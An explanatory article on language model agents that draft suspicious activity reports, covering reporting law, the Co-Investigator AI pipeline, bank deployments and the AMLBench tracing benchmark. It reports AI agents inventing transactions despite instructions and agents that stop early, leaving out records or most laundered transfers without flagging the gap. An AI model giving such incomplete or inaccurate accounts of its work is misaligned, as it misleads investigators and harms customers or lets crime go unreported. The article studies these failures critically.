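# Language model agents in suspicious activity reporting and compliance decisions

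## What a suspicious activity report is and what follows from it

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank, payment firm, casino, broker or other financial institution tells the authorities that it suspects a crime, usually fraud or money laundering. Some countries call it a suspicious transaction report, and Australia calls it a suspicious matter report. The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the national agency that collects such reports and makes them available to police. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and in Australia it is AUSTRAC. Preparing a report is mostly reading and writing. Someone reads account records, searches for names, decides whether the activity makes sense and writes up the findings. Institutions now give parts of that work to language model agents.

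A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly. This lets it summarise a file, answer questions about it and write a page of prose. By itself the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as one for a customer's incoming transfers over six months. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or stops. A drafting agent is one that gathers evidence on a customer this way, recommends a decision or writes the report. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that what the agent writes about a named person is true.

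Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer with $200,000 in cash cannot easily buy a flat with it. But the dealer can pay the cash into several accounts in small amounts, pass it through a company that does little real business, and buy the flat with what now looks like company profit. The bank sees the deposits and transfers but not the crime behind them. From its records, it may not be able to tell whether the account holder is the dealer, a "money mule" who knowingly or unknowingly lets someone else use the account, or a shopkeeper whose sales were unusually high that month.

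### From alert to filed report

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice on how much paperwork its rules cause, divides the reporting process into six stages. First, the institution runs a monitoring system, which can range from manual review to full automation. The system produces alerts, which are automatic flags on a customer or transaction. Second, someone decides whether each alert points to a real risk. In a large bank, a first-level analyst does this and can clear the alert (close it as innocent) or escalate it to a more senior investigator. Third, the investigator builds a case file of transactions, customer data, messages, search results and notes. Fourth, a compliance officer or committee decides whether the activity calls for a report. Fifth, the institution records the reasons for any decision not to report. Sixth,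 if a report is needed, staff pick the supporting documents, write the report, file it and store a copy. FinCEN adds that cases often return to an earlier stage for more information or another draft.

Each of these decisions can go wrong in two ways: someone can fail to escalate or report a case that they should have (a miss), or the institution can escalate or report an innocent customer (a false alarm). Many cases end without a report. FinCEN uses an average from a Bank Policy Institute paper on 13 banks, in which 42% of cases led to a report, and applies it to casinos and money transmitters too because it has no better figure.

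Once filed, the report goes into a database that investigators search by name, account or address. It may start an investigation, add a detail to one already under way, or go unread. Police can ask for the supporting documents, and the bank has to produce them. The bank seldom hears what happened to the report.

FinCEN estimates that it takes 20 minutes to review a case that might lead to a new report, 3 minutes if the report only continues an earlier one, and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. According to a summary of the notice by Verafin (2020), a seller of monitoring software, FinCEN estimates 25 to 315 minutes for the final stages of preparing a report. Its previous estimate was a single figure of 120 minutes. The range is wide because FinCEN sorted reports by complexity, and it expects follow-up reports to go quickly and some long, analytical ones to take several times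 as long as a standard one.

FinCEN estimated that the reports of 2019 took an average of 1.98 hours each, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) applies the same average to the 4.4 million reports of 2022. About 49 minutes of that time goes to drafting, filing and storing the report, and the rest goes to reviewing cases and documenting those that end without a report. Writing is therefore well under half of the labour even by the government's figures, which leave out monitoring, sifting alerts and assembling the case because FinCEN had no data on them. An industry survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, put the total at 21.41 hours per report, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The institute wants lighter rules and so has a reason to favour a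 high estimate, but the missing early stages probably explain a good part of the gap. An agent that gathers evidence would save the most time at those stages.

### Suspicion, not proof

Under the federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), a US bank must report one or more transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction is meant to hide that it does. The second is that the transaction is designed to get around the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. A parallel eCFR rule sets a lower threshold of $2,000 for money transmitters and similar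 firms. Any institution may also report smaller sums.

The last of those grounds does not depend on any particular crime. If a student's account suddenly receives $40,000 from abroad and the bank can find no explanation, it may well have to report the transfer. The report would not have been wrong even if the money later turned out to be an inheritance. A SAR states that something looked suspicious on the facts available, and is not a finding of guilt. A drafting agent can overstate the evidence by writing that a customer "laundered" money when the file shows only that the customer moved it.

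"Reason to suspect" also applies to institutions that noticed nothing. Money Laundering News (2018) reports that a federal court in New York treated the phrase as an objective standard in a March 2018 ruling. The test is whether the facts gave the firm reason to suspect, regardless of what its staff thought. The same logic would seem to cover a record that an agent retrieved but left out of its summary, because the bank had the record.

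Regulators do not expect banks to detect every illicit transaction, and FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US examiners' manual, acknowledges that no bank can. Examiners look mainly at policies and procedures, but they also check some individual filing decisions.

A bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect yet, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. When the activity continues after a first report, the agencies suggest filing a follow-up 30 days after the end of each 90-day period, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The same official answers, from October 2025, confirm that institutions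 need not document a decision not to file, which saves them the 25 minutes it would take. But a case that an agent recommended closing may then have no written reasons on file, which would make it hard to check later whether the closure was a miss.

Other countries use nearly the same standard but set different deadlines. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff in the regulated sector must report "as soon as is practicable" when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect laundering of any amount. English courts have held that suspecting means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the facts exist. Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 gives firms three business days after they form a suspicion, or 24 hours if it concerns the financing of terrorism. In the EU, national laws govern reporting until July 2027, when a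 single regulation will require prompt reports whatever the amount and human intervention in some automated decisions about customers. An Australian bank therefore has a few days for work on which an American one may spend a month, which makes a system that drafts reports in minutes more attractive.

### The narrative, and a broker that left things out

Much of the US form consists of boxes for the subject's identity, the dates, the amount and the type of suspected crime. Investigators depend on the narrative, the free text that explains what happened and why it is suspicious. In its 2003 guidance, FinCEN tells filers to cover who, what, when, where and why, and also how. It calls the first five the "five essential elements", and the courts have since used that name for all six. Most narratives are short. In 2019, 44% were half a page or less and another 39% were no more than a page.

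*SEC v. Alpine Securities* shows that a firm can be sued over bad narratives. Alpine was a broker specialising in penny stocks, low-priced shares whose prices are easy to manipulate. In 2012 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, found that the firm had failed to file some reports and had filed many inadequate ones. Two years later examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed 252 of Alpine's reports. According to the Southern District of New York (2018), they concluded that half left out key information that Alpine had at the time, and that the narratives were generally boilerplate. The omissions included customers' criminal or regulatory histories, foreign involvement, and the fact that a company behind the shares had once been a shell. The examiners also suspected that Alpine was obscuring the activity on purpose.

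The court reprinted one of these narratives, which reads like a filled-in template. The filer describes a foreign broker-dealer that regularly deposits large volumes of cheap shares, remarks that "for that reason this transaction may be suspicious in nature", and gives the date, size and value of one more deposit. The SEC objected that the narrative omitted basic customer information, the fact that the deposit was far out of proportion to normal trading in the share, and the fact that the holder of the sub-account was foreign. It did not object that anything in the narrative was false.

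The SEC alleged 1,593 deficient narratives and said Alpine's own support files contained the missing facts each time, according to Paul, Weiss' *Decision Provides Rare Judicial Guidance on SAR Filing Requirements*. The courts held that a report without the basic elements is "deficient as a matter of law", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *SEC Settles Charges Against Broker-Dealer for SAR-Related Deficiencies* (2021). The trial judge found 2,720 violations: deficient narratives, missing reports on sales that followed suspicious deposits, and missing support files. The judge refused to rule for the SEC without a trial on hundreds of other alleged violations, and the SEC dropped them. The SEC asked for a penalty of $22.7 million and Alpine argued for no more than $720,000, according to the Southern District of New York's penalty ruling, *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine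 Securities Corporation* (2019). The judge set the penalty at $12 million, which the Second Circuit upheld in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2020).

Alpine was a broker, and the SEC sued under its own record-keeping rule for brokers, so the judgment does not bind banks directly. Leotta and Wilson (2025) note in *SEC Shouldn't Complicate Broker-Dealers' AML Compliance* that, as of March 2025, the Second Circuit was the only federal appeals court to have considered whether the SEC may bring such cases. But the reporting duty for banks has almost the same wording. Banks, like brokers, must keep supporting documents for five years, and the law treats those documents as part of the filing. An examiner can compare the narrative with the case file and look for what is missing. The obvious check on a draft written by a language model is to test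 each statement against the file, but this does not detect omissions, and the Alpine narrative might well have passed.

### Who pays for a mistake

Fines for weak reporting can be far larger than Alpine's. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty yet against a broker. The firm had failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign currency wires worth over $10 billion, after promising in an earlier settlement to fix the problem, and had failed to report hundreds of suspicious transactions on time. According to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*, the SEC added $20 million for late reports. Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026) cites for comparison FinCEN's much larger penalties against the crypto exchange Binance ($3.4 billion) and TD Bank ($1.3 billion).

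Enforcement may become more selective. US agencies have proposed rules under which supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and leave isolated technical ones alone, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that FinCEN's director has also said the Treasury may raise the reporting thresholds.

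The Bank Secrecy Act's civil penalties also apply to individual officers and employees who wilfully break the rules. In 2014 FinCEN fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transmitter MoneyGram, $1 million over failures that included unfiled reports. Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In Britain, the officer a firm nominates to receive internal reports can be imprisoned for up to five years for failing to pass on a report that warranted it. A compliance officer who approves an agent's recommendation to close a case personally takes on some of that risk.

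A bank faces no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent person. The US rule protects a bank and its staff from liability to anyone for filing a report, and for not telling the subject about it. The Second Circuit held in 1999 that this protection does not depend on good faith, although another appeals court had required at least a good-faith suspicion. This imbalance gives banks an incentive to file when in doubt. Reporting a weak suspicion mainly to avoid a penalty for not reporting is called defensive filing. An institution that tunes an agent to reduce its own legal exposure will tend to build in the same preference for filing.

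A false alarm harms the customer, who is in a poor position to object. Banks and their employees may not disclose a report or anything that would reveal that it exists. A bank that receives a subpoena for a report must refuse and notify FinCEN. US law also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. In Britain, telling the customer is the crime of "tipping off", punishable by up to two years in prison. There are sound reasons for this secrecy, since a warned suspect can move the money or threaten whoever filed the report. But if a bank files a false statement about a person, that person will normally never see it and cannot correct it.

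Customers do notice when their account stops working. The US reporting rule does not require a bank to freeze or close the account of someone it reports, but banks often choose to. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can protect itself from prosecution by asking the National Crime Agency for consent before it moves the money. It may then wait seven working days, plus another 31 days if the agency refuses. The businessman Jayesh Shah sued HSBC's private bank over transfers it had delayed this way in 2006 and 2007, claiming losses of more than $300 million. The High Court ruled for the bank in 2012 because its staff had genuinely suspected money laundering, which was enough even if Shah was innocent.

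American banks have often told such customers nothing, partly out of caution about the secrecy rule. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC tried to encourage more openness with their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). It explains that the rule covers the report but not the underlying facts. A bank may ask where money came from, discuss particular transactions, and tell a customer that a restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, even if a shrewd customer could guess that a report exists. *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), from the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, comments that this is probably more than some institutions had thought permissible. But the statement doesn't require banks to explain anything, so customers still depend on the bank's willingness to talk.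 Any agent that writes to customers has to follow the same rule, and it may have the draft report in its context while it writes.

### The neighbouring decisions

Compliance departments use the same staff, and increasingly the same software, for three related jobs, one of which is sanctions screening. Governments publish lists of people, companies and ships that it is illegal to do business with, and software compares customers and payments with these lists. Someone then has to decide whether the Ali Hassan sending rent money is the Ali Hassan on the list. This decision depends on who he is, and hardly at all on whether his payment looks suspicious. A US institution can owe a civil penalty for a prohibited payment even if it did not know who was behind it, while a wrong match holds up an innocent person's money.

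Customer due diligence means finding out who a customer is, what the customer does for a living and, for a company, who owns it. In November 2026 the US regulator FinCEN proposed a rule that would make permanent an existing exemption, under which banks don't have to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The rule would also specify what banks must learn about each owner.

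The third job is the adverse news check, a search for press reports that link a customer to crime. FinCEN found that UBS failed at this too, because it did not properly weigh reports tying wealthy clients to corruption and fraud, even when one of its own affiliates raised concerns. In the same announcement, the agency warned firms against merely "papering" over apparent risks by producing a document in place of a judgment, and language models make documents very easy to produce.

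All three jobs contribute to the suspicious activity report. The bank can only say that a transaction is unusual for a customer if due diligence has established what is normal for that customer. If the bank mistakes a news article about another Ali Hassan for one about its customer, an ordinary transfer can look suspicious.

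## How an agent turns an alert into a draft report

A hypothetical small bakery deposits cash in its bank account 14 times in 21 days. The deposits total $131,600, and each is under $10,000. The day after the last deposit, the bakery wires $128,000 to a trading company abroad.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, whoever makes them. Some people split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid that report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money is lawful. Monitoring software therefore looks for runs of deposits just below the limit, and the bakery would set off an alert. An investigator, or an agent, would then put together a case file something like this one, in which every name and figure is invented:

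| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Customer profile | Linden Street Bakery, one shop, customer since 2019. Owner: Martin Cole. Expected cash deposits: up to $25,000 a month. Expected foreign payments: none. |
| Cash deposits | 14 deposits at two branches, 3 to 23 March 2026. Smallest $9,000, largest $9,800, total $131,600. |
| Previous 12 months | Cash deposits averaged $22,000 a month. Largest single deposit: $3,100. No foreign wires. |
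| Wire | $128,000 on 24 March 2026 to Norvant Trading Ltd, Hong Kong. Stated purpose: "equipment". |
| Customer message | 25 March: Cole writes that the cash came from catering jobs and the wire pays for two ovens. No invoice attached. |
| Web search | A 2021 news article about the fraud conviction of a Martin Cole in another state. No date of birth, no mention of a bakery. |

The file gives the bank good reason to be suspicious, but it does not show that Cole laundered money. Any report should include Cole's explanation, even though nothing in the file supports it yet, and should leave out the news article unless someone can show that it is about him.

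### Why a single prompt did not work

The simplest way to get a draft is to paste the whole file into a language model's prompt (the text the model receives) and ask for a narrative. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes trying this on raw case data with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent and followed the expected format on tidy, simple cases, but became unreliable on cases with several subjects, overlapping types of crime and long transaction histories. The models invented transactions, notes and contacts between people, even when explicitly told not to add information. Drafting was fast, but investigators had to check and correct so much that they saved no time overall.

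This is more a report of experience than an experiment. Naik and colleagues do not give the number of cases they tried or the share of drafts that contained inventions. The rates of 20–30% and more that they mention come from other work on language models in general. The models they tested are also several generations old, and a current one would probably do better with the same prompt. But weak language models are not the only source of invented evidence. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system that fills in a fixed template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" for a case in which it had identified no payment.

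### The pipeline, step by step

Naik and colleagues' system, Co-Investigator AI, divides the work among many components, some of them language models and some ordinary software.

**Structuring the data.** This step turns transaction records, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals into structured summaries. The bakery's 14 ledger entries might become one line with the number of deposits, the dates, the range and the total. Every later step works from these summaries, so if they leave out Cole's message about the ovens, the rest of the system will treat the wire as unexplained.

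The summaries then pass through a filter called AI-Privacy Guard, which replaces confidential details before any text goes to an outside language model. For example, "Martin Cole" might become "Person A". The filter uses RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that is good at labelling text, and a statistical method that keeps neighbouring labels consistent, so that a first name and a surname count as one name. It has to be fast and handle web page code, chat messages and very long inputs. Naik and colleagues don't report how often it misses a name.

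**Classifying the crime.** The agent uses the masked data to produce a ranked list of possible crime types, each with a confidence score. One set of tools searches the records and messages for warning signs, such as unusual payments or account access. Models that combine many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the data, then turn those signs into scores. The crime types include romance scams, elder exploitation, identity theft and money mule schemes. For the bakery, structuring might rank first. Naik and colleagues mention no category for innocent activity, although low scores for every crime could serve the same purpose.

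**Planning.** A planning agent receives the ranked list, along with any feedback from other agents and instructions from the investigator. It then chooses which specialist agents to start.

**Specialist analysis.** Seven specialist agents cover transaction fraud, the volume and speed of payments, country risk, the text of messages and payment notes, odd locations, signs of account takeover or misuse, and patterns of disputed payments. Each receives masked data and returns findings. The volume specialist should notice that the bakery deposited about six times its usual monthly cash in three weeks. The case has no disputed payments, so a good plan leaves out the dispute specialist. Leaving out the text specialist is riskier, because it is the agent most likely to pick up Cole's explanation.

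**Searching outside sources.** Another agent takes a subject or a question and returns news reports, sanctions flags and official warnings. It connects to these sources through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools and data. A search for "Person A" would find nothing useful, so this agent presumably needs the real name, but Naik and colleagues don't include it in their list of points where their filter masks and unmasks data. The article about the other Martin Cole could also enter the file at this step.

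The filter now restores the real names, and the drafting agent combines the specialists' findings, the search results and background on the rules into a narrative. It uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before the final text, and attaches confidence scores to parts of the draft. Naik and colleagues do not make clear whether the drafting model sees the real names or software inserts them afterwards. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the masking protects the customer only if the names are inserted afterwards.

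A sound draft on the bakery could be quite short:

> Linden Street Bakery, a single shop owned by Martin Cole, deposited $131,600 in cash in 14 transactions at two branches between 3 and 23 March 2026. Each deposit was between $9,000 and $9,800, below the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash. In the previous 12 months the bakery's cash deposits averaged $22,000 a month, and no single deposit exceeded $3,100. On 24 March the bakery wired $128,000 to Norvant Trading Ltd in Hong Kong, its first foreign wire in more than 12 months. On 25 March Mr Cole told the bank that the cash came from catering jobs and that the wire paid for two ovens. The bank holds no invoice or other record that supports either explanation. The bank is reporting the activity because the pattern of deposits is consistent with structuring, and because it cannot establish where the cash came from or what the wire was for.

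A reader can trace each factual sentence in the draft to a row of the case file. The draft includes Cole's explanation, states what the bank does not know and leaves out the conviction. An investigator might still use part of the 30-day filing period to ask for the oven invoice.

A validation agent receives the draft, along with the structured data, the specialists' findings and stored regulatory guidance. It uses fixed rules to compare amounts, dates, places and identities, and a language model to judge whether the text is coherent and complete. It then lists any mismatches and omissions. This would catch a draft that wrongly gave the total as $136,100, but probably not a total that the first step had already got wrong, because the agent checks the draft against the system's own summaries.

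**Investigator feedback.** A human investigator edits the flagged draft, and a feedback agent records the edits and feeds them into the next version. The filter masks the names again before a draft goes to any external feedback system or review interface. Naik and colleagues reject what they call an "approve-and-go" approach and intend for a person to rework their drafts.

The system also keeps a lasting memory of regulations, earlier narratives and their outcomes, and patterns typical of each crime. This keeps reports consistent, but if one investigator leaves in a phrase that overstates the evidence, the system may repeat it in reports on other customers.

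### Six investigators and a "61%" saving

In one of two evaluations, done before the system's release, Naik and colleagues compared its drafts with narratives written by investigators. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). They describe the scores as consistently high but do not publish them.

Six experienced investigators from a large financial technology company also rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness of the narrative and 3.06 for efficiency gains. The parts of the system that look for specific warning signs mostly scored higher: 3.50 for transaction analysis, 3.80 for country risk, 4.00 for volume and speed, and 5.00 for odd locations.

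Naik and colleagues then relabel the efficiency score twice. They divide 3.06 by 5 and list the result as 61% "effectiveness". In their summary of the results they list it as "Time Savings (61%)", and they conclude that the system saves investigators "significant time (around 61%)". But they report no timings with or without the system. The 3.06 is an average of opinions, barely above the middle of the scale.

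The conversion to a percentage is also odd, because the lowest possible rating is 1. If all six investigators had found the drafts useless, the same arithmetic would have given a time saving of 20%. Counting 1 as zero and 5 as 100% lowers the score to about 52%, but that would not measure time either.

The other percentages have the same problem. Naik and colleagues describe a draft as "70% complete" based on a completeness score of 3.52, although nobody counted which required facts were present. They describe the score of 5.00 for odd locations as "perfect accuracy", but don't report how many anomalies were found and missed. They also don't say how many drafts the investigators read, and they didn't include human-written narratives among them for comparison.

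Six experienced people rated the drafts fairly complete and moderately helpful. That is encouraging for an early system, but a bank can't use these ratings to estimate how many hours it would save. Even if the 61% cut were real and applied to FinCEN's figure of 49 minutes for drafting, filing and storing, it would save only about half an hour per report. And without a comparison on the same cases, it is unknown whether the long pipeline's drafts contain less invented material than those from the single prompt it replaced.

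### Keeping the case file in the building

A case file contains the customer's name and payments and shows that the bank suspects the customer, so the secrecy rule gives the bank a strong reason to keep the file in-house. But the strongest language models run on their developers' or large cloud companies' servers, so a bank that uses one normally has to send the file out. Masking reduces the exposure but does not remove it, because the analysis needs the dates and amounts, and someone with other records of the bakery's payments could recognise them.

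Alternatively, the bank can self-host an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on computers it controls. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026), a later paper by three of the people behind Co-Investigator AI, recommends this partly because it gives the bank control over its data. Another reason is that model providers block certain prompts as a safety measure, and a laundering case may legitimately contain text that triggers a refusal. Outside services can also slow down when other customers are busy, and their costs are harder to predict.

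Turkish law requires banks to keep their information systems, including cloud services, in the country and lets them send personal data abroad only under strict conditions. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) therefore concludes that a bank there needs a model it can run itself. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment fraud, mentions that a self-hosted model also has the advantage of changing only when the bank changes it. That should make it easier to explain an old decision to an examiner. But the bank has to retrain and redeploy the model to keep up with new kinds of fraud.

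Self-hosting a model can be fairly cheap for this kind of work. Most compliance prompts begin with the same long block of policy text, definitions and formatting rules, and only the evidence differs from case to case, so a server can store its computation on the shared part and reuse it. In another test, Naik and colleagues adjusted how many requests their server handled at once and how it used memory. Its throughput rose from between 612 and 650 requests an hour to 3,600, which cut the projected need from about ten graphics processors to three or four.

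There is much less evidence on quality. In a trial on just four samples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found about 85% of the correct crime labels, and about 85% of the labels it gave were right. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were about as precise but found only half of the correct labels. Larger models on outside servers did better on some tasks where missing a risk factor matters most. All the cases were synthetic. Naik and colleagues present these figures as rough guidance and say their automatic quality checks do not replace human investigators.

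Small models can do well on narrow tasks. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, a paper from PayPal, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model further on only 219 examples and added fixed rules to correct its output. They report that this combination can match a frontier model's accuracy on structured compliance evaluations. Writing a narrative about several people and hundreds of transactions is a much broader task, and a bank that chooses a small model to protect its customers' data may miss evidence as a result.

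### Who uses these agents, and what they may decide

A large US deployment takes a middle course on confidentiality, keeping client data within infrastructure that the vendor controls, according to FIS (2026). FIS, which runs core banking systems for thousands of institutions, built the agent with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When a case opens, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of crime and brings the riskiest cases to investigators, who keep control of every decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first to work with it. FIS announced that the agent was commercially available on 16 October 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reports that banks can buy it without being FIS clients.

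The efficiency claims for this agent come from the companies selling and using it. FIS's May announcement promised to cut investigations both "from hours to minutes" and "from days to minutes". By November, FIS and Amalgamated Bank were forecasting a cut of about 98% in investigation time, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). That would shorten a five-hour investigation to six minutes, which leaves little time for a person to read the file. FIS said it would evaluate the agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and review time. It did not list the correctness of the agent's conclusions, although it does promise fewer false positives and better narratives.

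OnePay, an American consumer finance company, built its own agent and describes it in more detail. An alert starts the investigation automatically. The agent gathers the customer's profile, risk scores and transactions, assesses them against company policy, searches the web, and writes a report that recommends an outcome. OnePay fixed the order of these steps because, with looser instructions, the agent skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. A human analyst always makes the decision. OnePay also found that when the agent misapplied a policy, the policy was nearly always ambiguous, and that rewriting it helped the human analysts too. The company logs the data and reasoning behind each report but has not published an error rate.

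First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), with $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents from its software supplier, Verafin, for two related jobs: closer checks on higher-risk customers and sanctions alerts. Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports a 50% reduction in the time spent on them. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports a similar figure from the bank that also covers fraud and money-laundering alerts. Zenus Bank is also adding investigation agents, according to *Inside Zenus Bank’s Award-Winning AI-Powered Compliance Program* (2026), a blog post by its supplier, NICE Actimize.

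Other products give the model a smaller role. Oracle (2025) announced agents whose narratives supplement an investigator's own analysis. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), separate software scores customers for signs of being money mules, and a language model only explains the score to analysts in plain language. The live system's prompt instructs the model to look for suspicious patterns that explain the score, but does not request innocent explanations. Such a model could describe the bakery's deposits accurately without mentioning the ovens, so an analyst who relies on the text may see only the reasons for suspicion.

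Both FIS and OnePay leave the final decision to a person, but Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushers in a New Age of Automation* (2025) lists deciding whether to close or escalate a case among the tasks agents can automate in customer reviews. In *From Automation to Intelligence*, also for Verafin, Taylor (2026) expects banks to let agents decide lower-risk cases as trust grows, and compares this to tuning a traditional monitoring system. The comparison is a bit generous. An examiner can read a rule that ignores deposits under $3,000 and work out exactly which customers it affects. An agent's decision to close a case depends on which records it retrieved and how it interpreted them, so the examiner would have to review the individual cases.

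## Gathering evidence and deciding when to stop

Suppose the agent on the bakery case retrieves the deposits, the previous year's activity and the wire, then starts writing without opening the customer's messages. Every sentence in its draft is true, but the investigator does not learn from it that Martin Cole gave an explanation, or that an oven invoice might settle the matter.

Stopping early can also help a launderer. Suppose Cole has a personal account at the same bank, and a week after the wire that account receives $120,000 from another company in Hong Kong. An agent that looks only at the business account will write an accurate report but miss the money coming back. The gap in the first case harms Cole, while this one harms the bank because it held the missing fact, as Alpine did. Checking the draft against the case file would not catch either error, because the missing record never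 entered the file.

Banks cannot easily measure how much their agents leave out, because nobody has a complete list of what the agents should have found. Researchers have come closer to measuring this for stolen cryptocurrency, because its movements are public.

### Following stolen money on a public ledger

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of payments that anyone can read. It identifies accounts by addresses, which are long strings of characters, instead of names. Cryptocurrency thieves usually pass what they steal through many addresses and swap it for other currencies on the way, and investigators try to reconstruct the route. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 24 real cases from 2018 to 2025. The cases contain 5.05 million transfers, of which about 692,000 are labeled as part of the laundering. The smallest case has 32 transfers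 and the largest, the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, has 2.6 million.

In half of the cases, the agent starts with only two or three known transfers. It has four tools for reading records, which let it look up one transfer, list the money entering or leaving an address, list every transfer within one transaction, or search by address, currency and time. Four more tools find possible links, such as a swap between currencies, a payment passed straight on, a sum split among several recipients, or several sums gathered in one place. Long results come in pages, and the agent has to request each page. It can make several queries in a round and has at most 50 rounds. It finishes by submitting a list of the transfers it considers part of the case.

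Under its standing instructions, the agent must keep track of accounts it has not examined, finish every page, and not stop just because it has found one connection. It must also not pad the list with speculative transfers.

Let R be the set of transfers labelled as laundering, O the set that appeared in any query result, and S the set the agent submitted. |R| is the number of transfers in R, and S ∩ R is the set of transfers that are in both S and R. Fu and colleagues then calculate:

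- Precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|, the share of submitted transfers that carry the label.
- Recall = |S ∩ R| / |R|, the share of labelled transfers that the agent submitted.
- Observation coverage = |O ∩ R| / |R|, the share of labelled transfers that the agent came across at all.
- Retention = |S ∩ O ∩ R| / |O ∩ R|, the share of the labelled transfers it came across that it went on to submit.

The agent may only submit transfers it has come across, so recall equals coverage multiplied by retention. Measuring the two separately shows whether the agent missed a transfer because it never looked or because it looked and left the transfer out.

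The case of the 2021 theft from Vulcan Forged, a cryptocurrency games company, has 1,090 labelled transfers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started from nine known ones, found 1,299 transfers in 13 rounds, and submitted 712. All 712 were labelled, so precision was 100%. The 1,299 included every labelled transfer, so coverage was also 100%. However, the agent left out 378 of the labelled transfers it had found, so retention was 712/1,090, or 65.32%. Because coverage was 100%, recall was also 65.32%.

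### High precision, and most of the money missing

Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra once on each case. These are some of the results:

| Case | Labelled transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.32% | 100% | 65.32% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.17% | 0.36% | 0.62% | 56.86% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.20% | 0.98% | 2.19% | 44.92% |
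| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.88% | 2.49% | 75.50% |
| ATO | 51 | 333 | 15.32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.56% | 94.23% | 100% | 94.23% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.67% | 0.53% | 100% | 0.53% |
| Average of all 24 | | | 80.82% | 59.74% | 84.73% | 68.76% |

The average recall of 59.74% weights a case with 20 labelled transfers the same as one with 431,719. Across all the cases combined, the agent found about 12,000 of the 692,000 labelled transfers, or 1.7%. Nearly all the transfers it missed were in the three largest cases, where precision stayed above 85% but recall fell below 2%. In PlusToken, all 903 submitted transfers were labelled, but a report based on them would have left out more than 47,000 other labelled transfers.

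The agent would have failed in those three cases even with better judgement about when to stop. In Upbit it stopped after 34 of its 50 rounds, but at that pace it would have needed roughly 5,500 to find everything. Tracing on that scale needs a program that follows transfers in bulk, with the agent choosing where it searches. The agent can still report how little of the case it covered. An investigator who receives 903 correct transfers without that warning could easily mistake them for the whole scheme.

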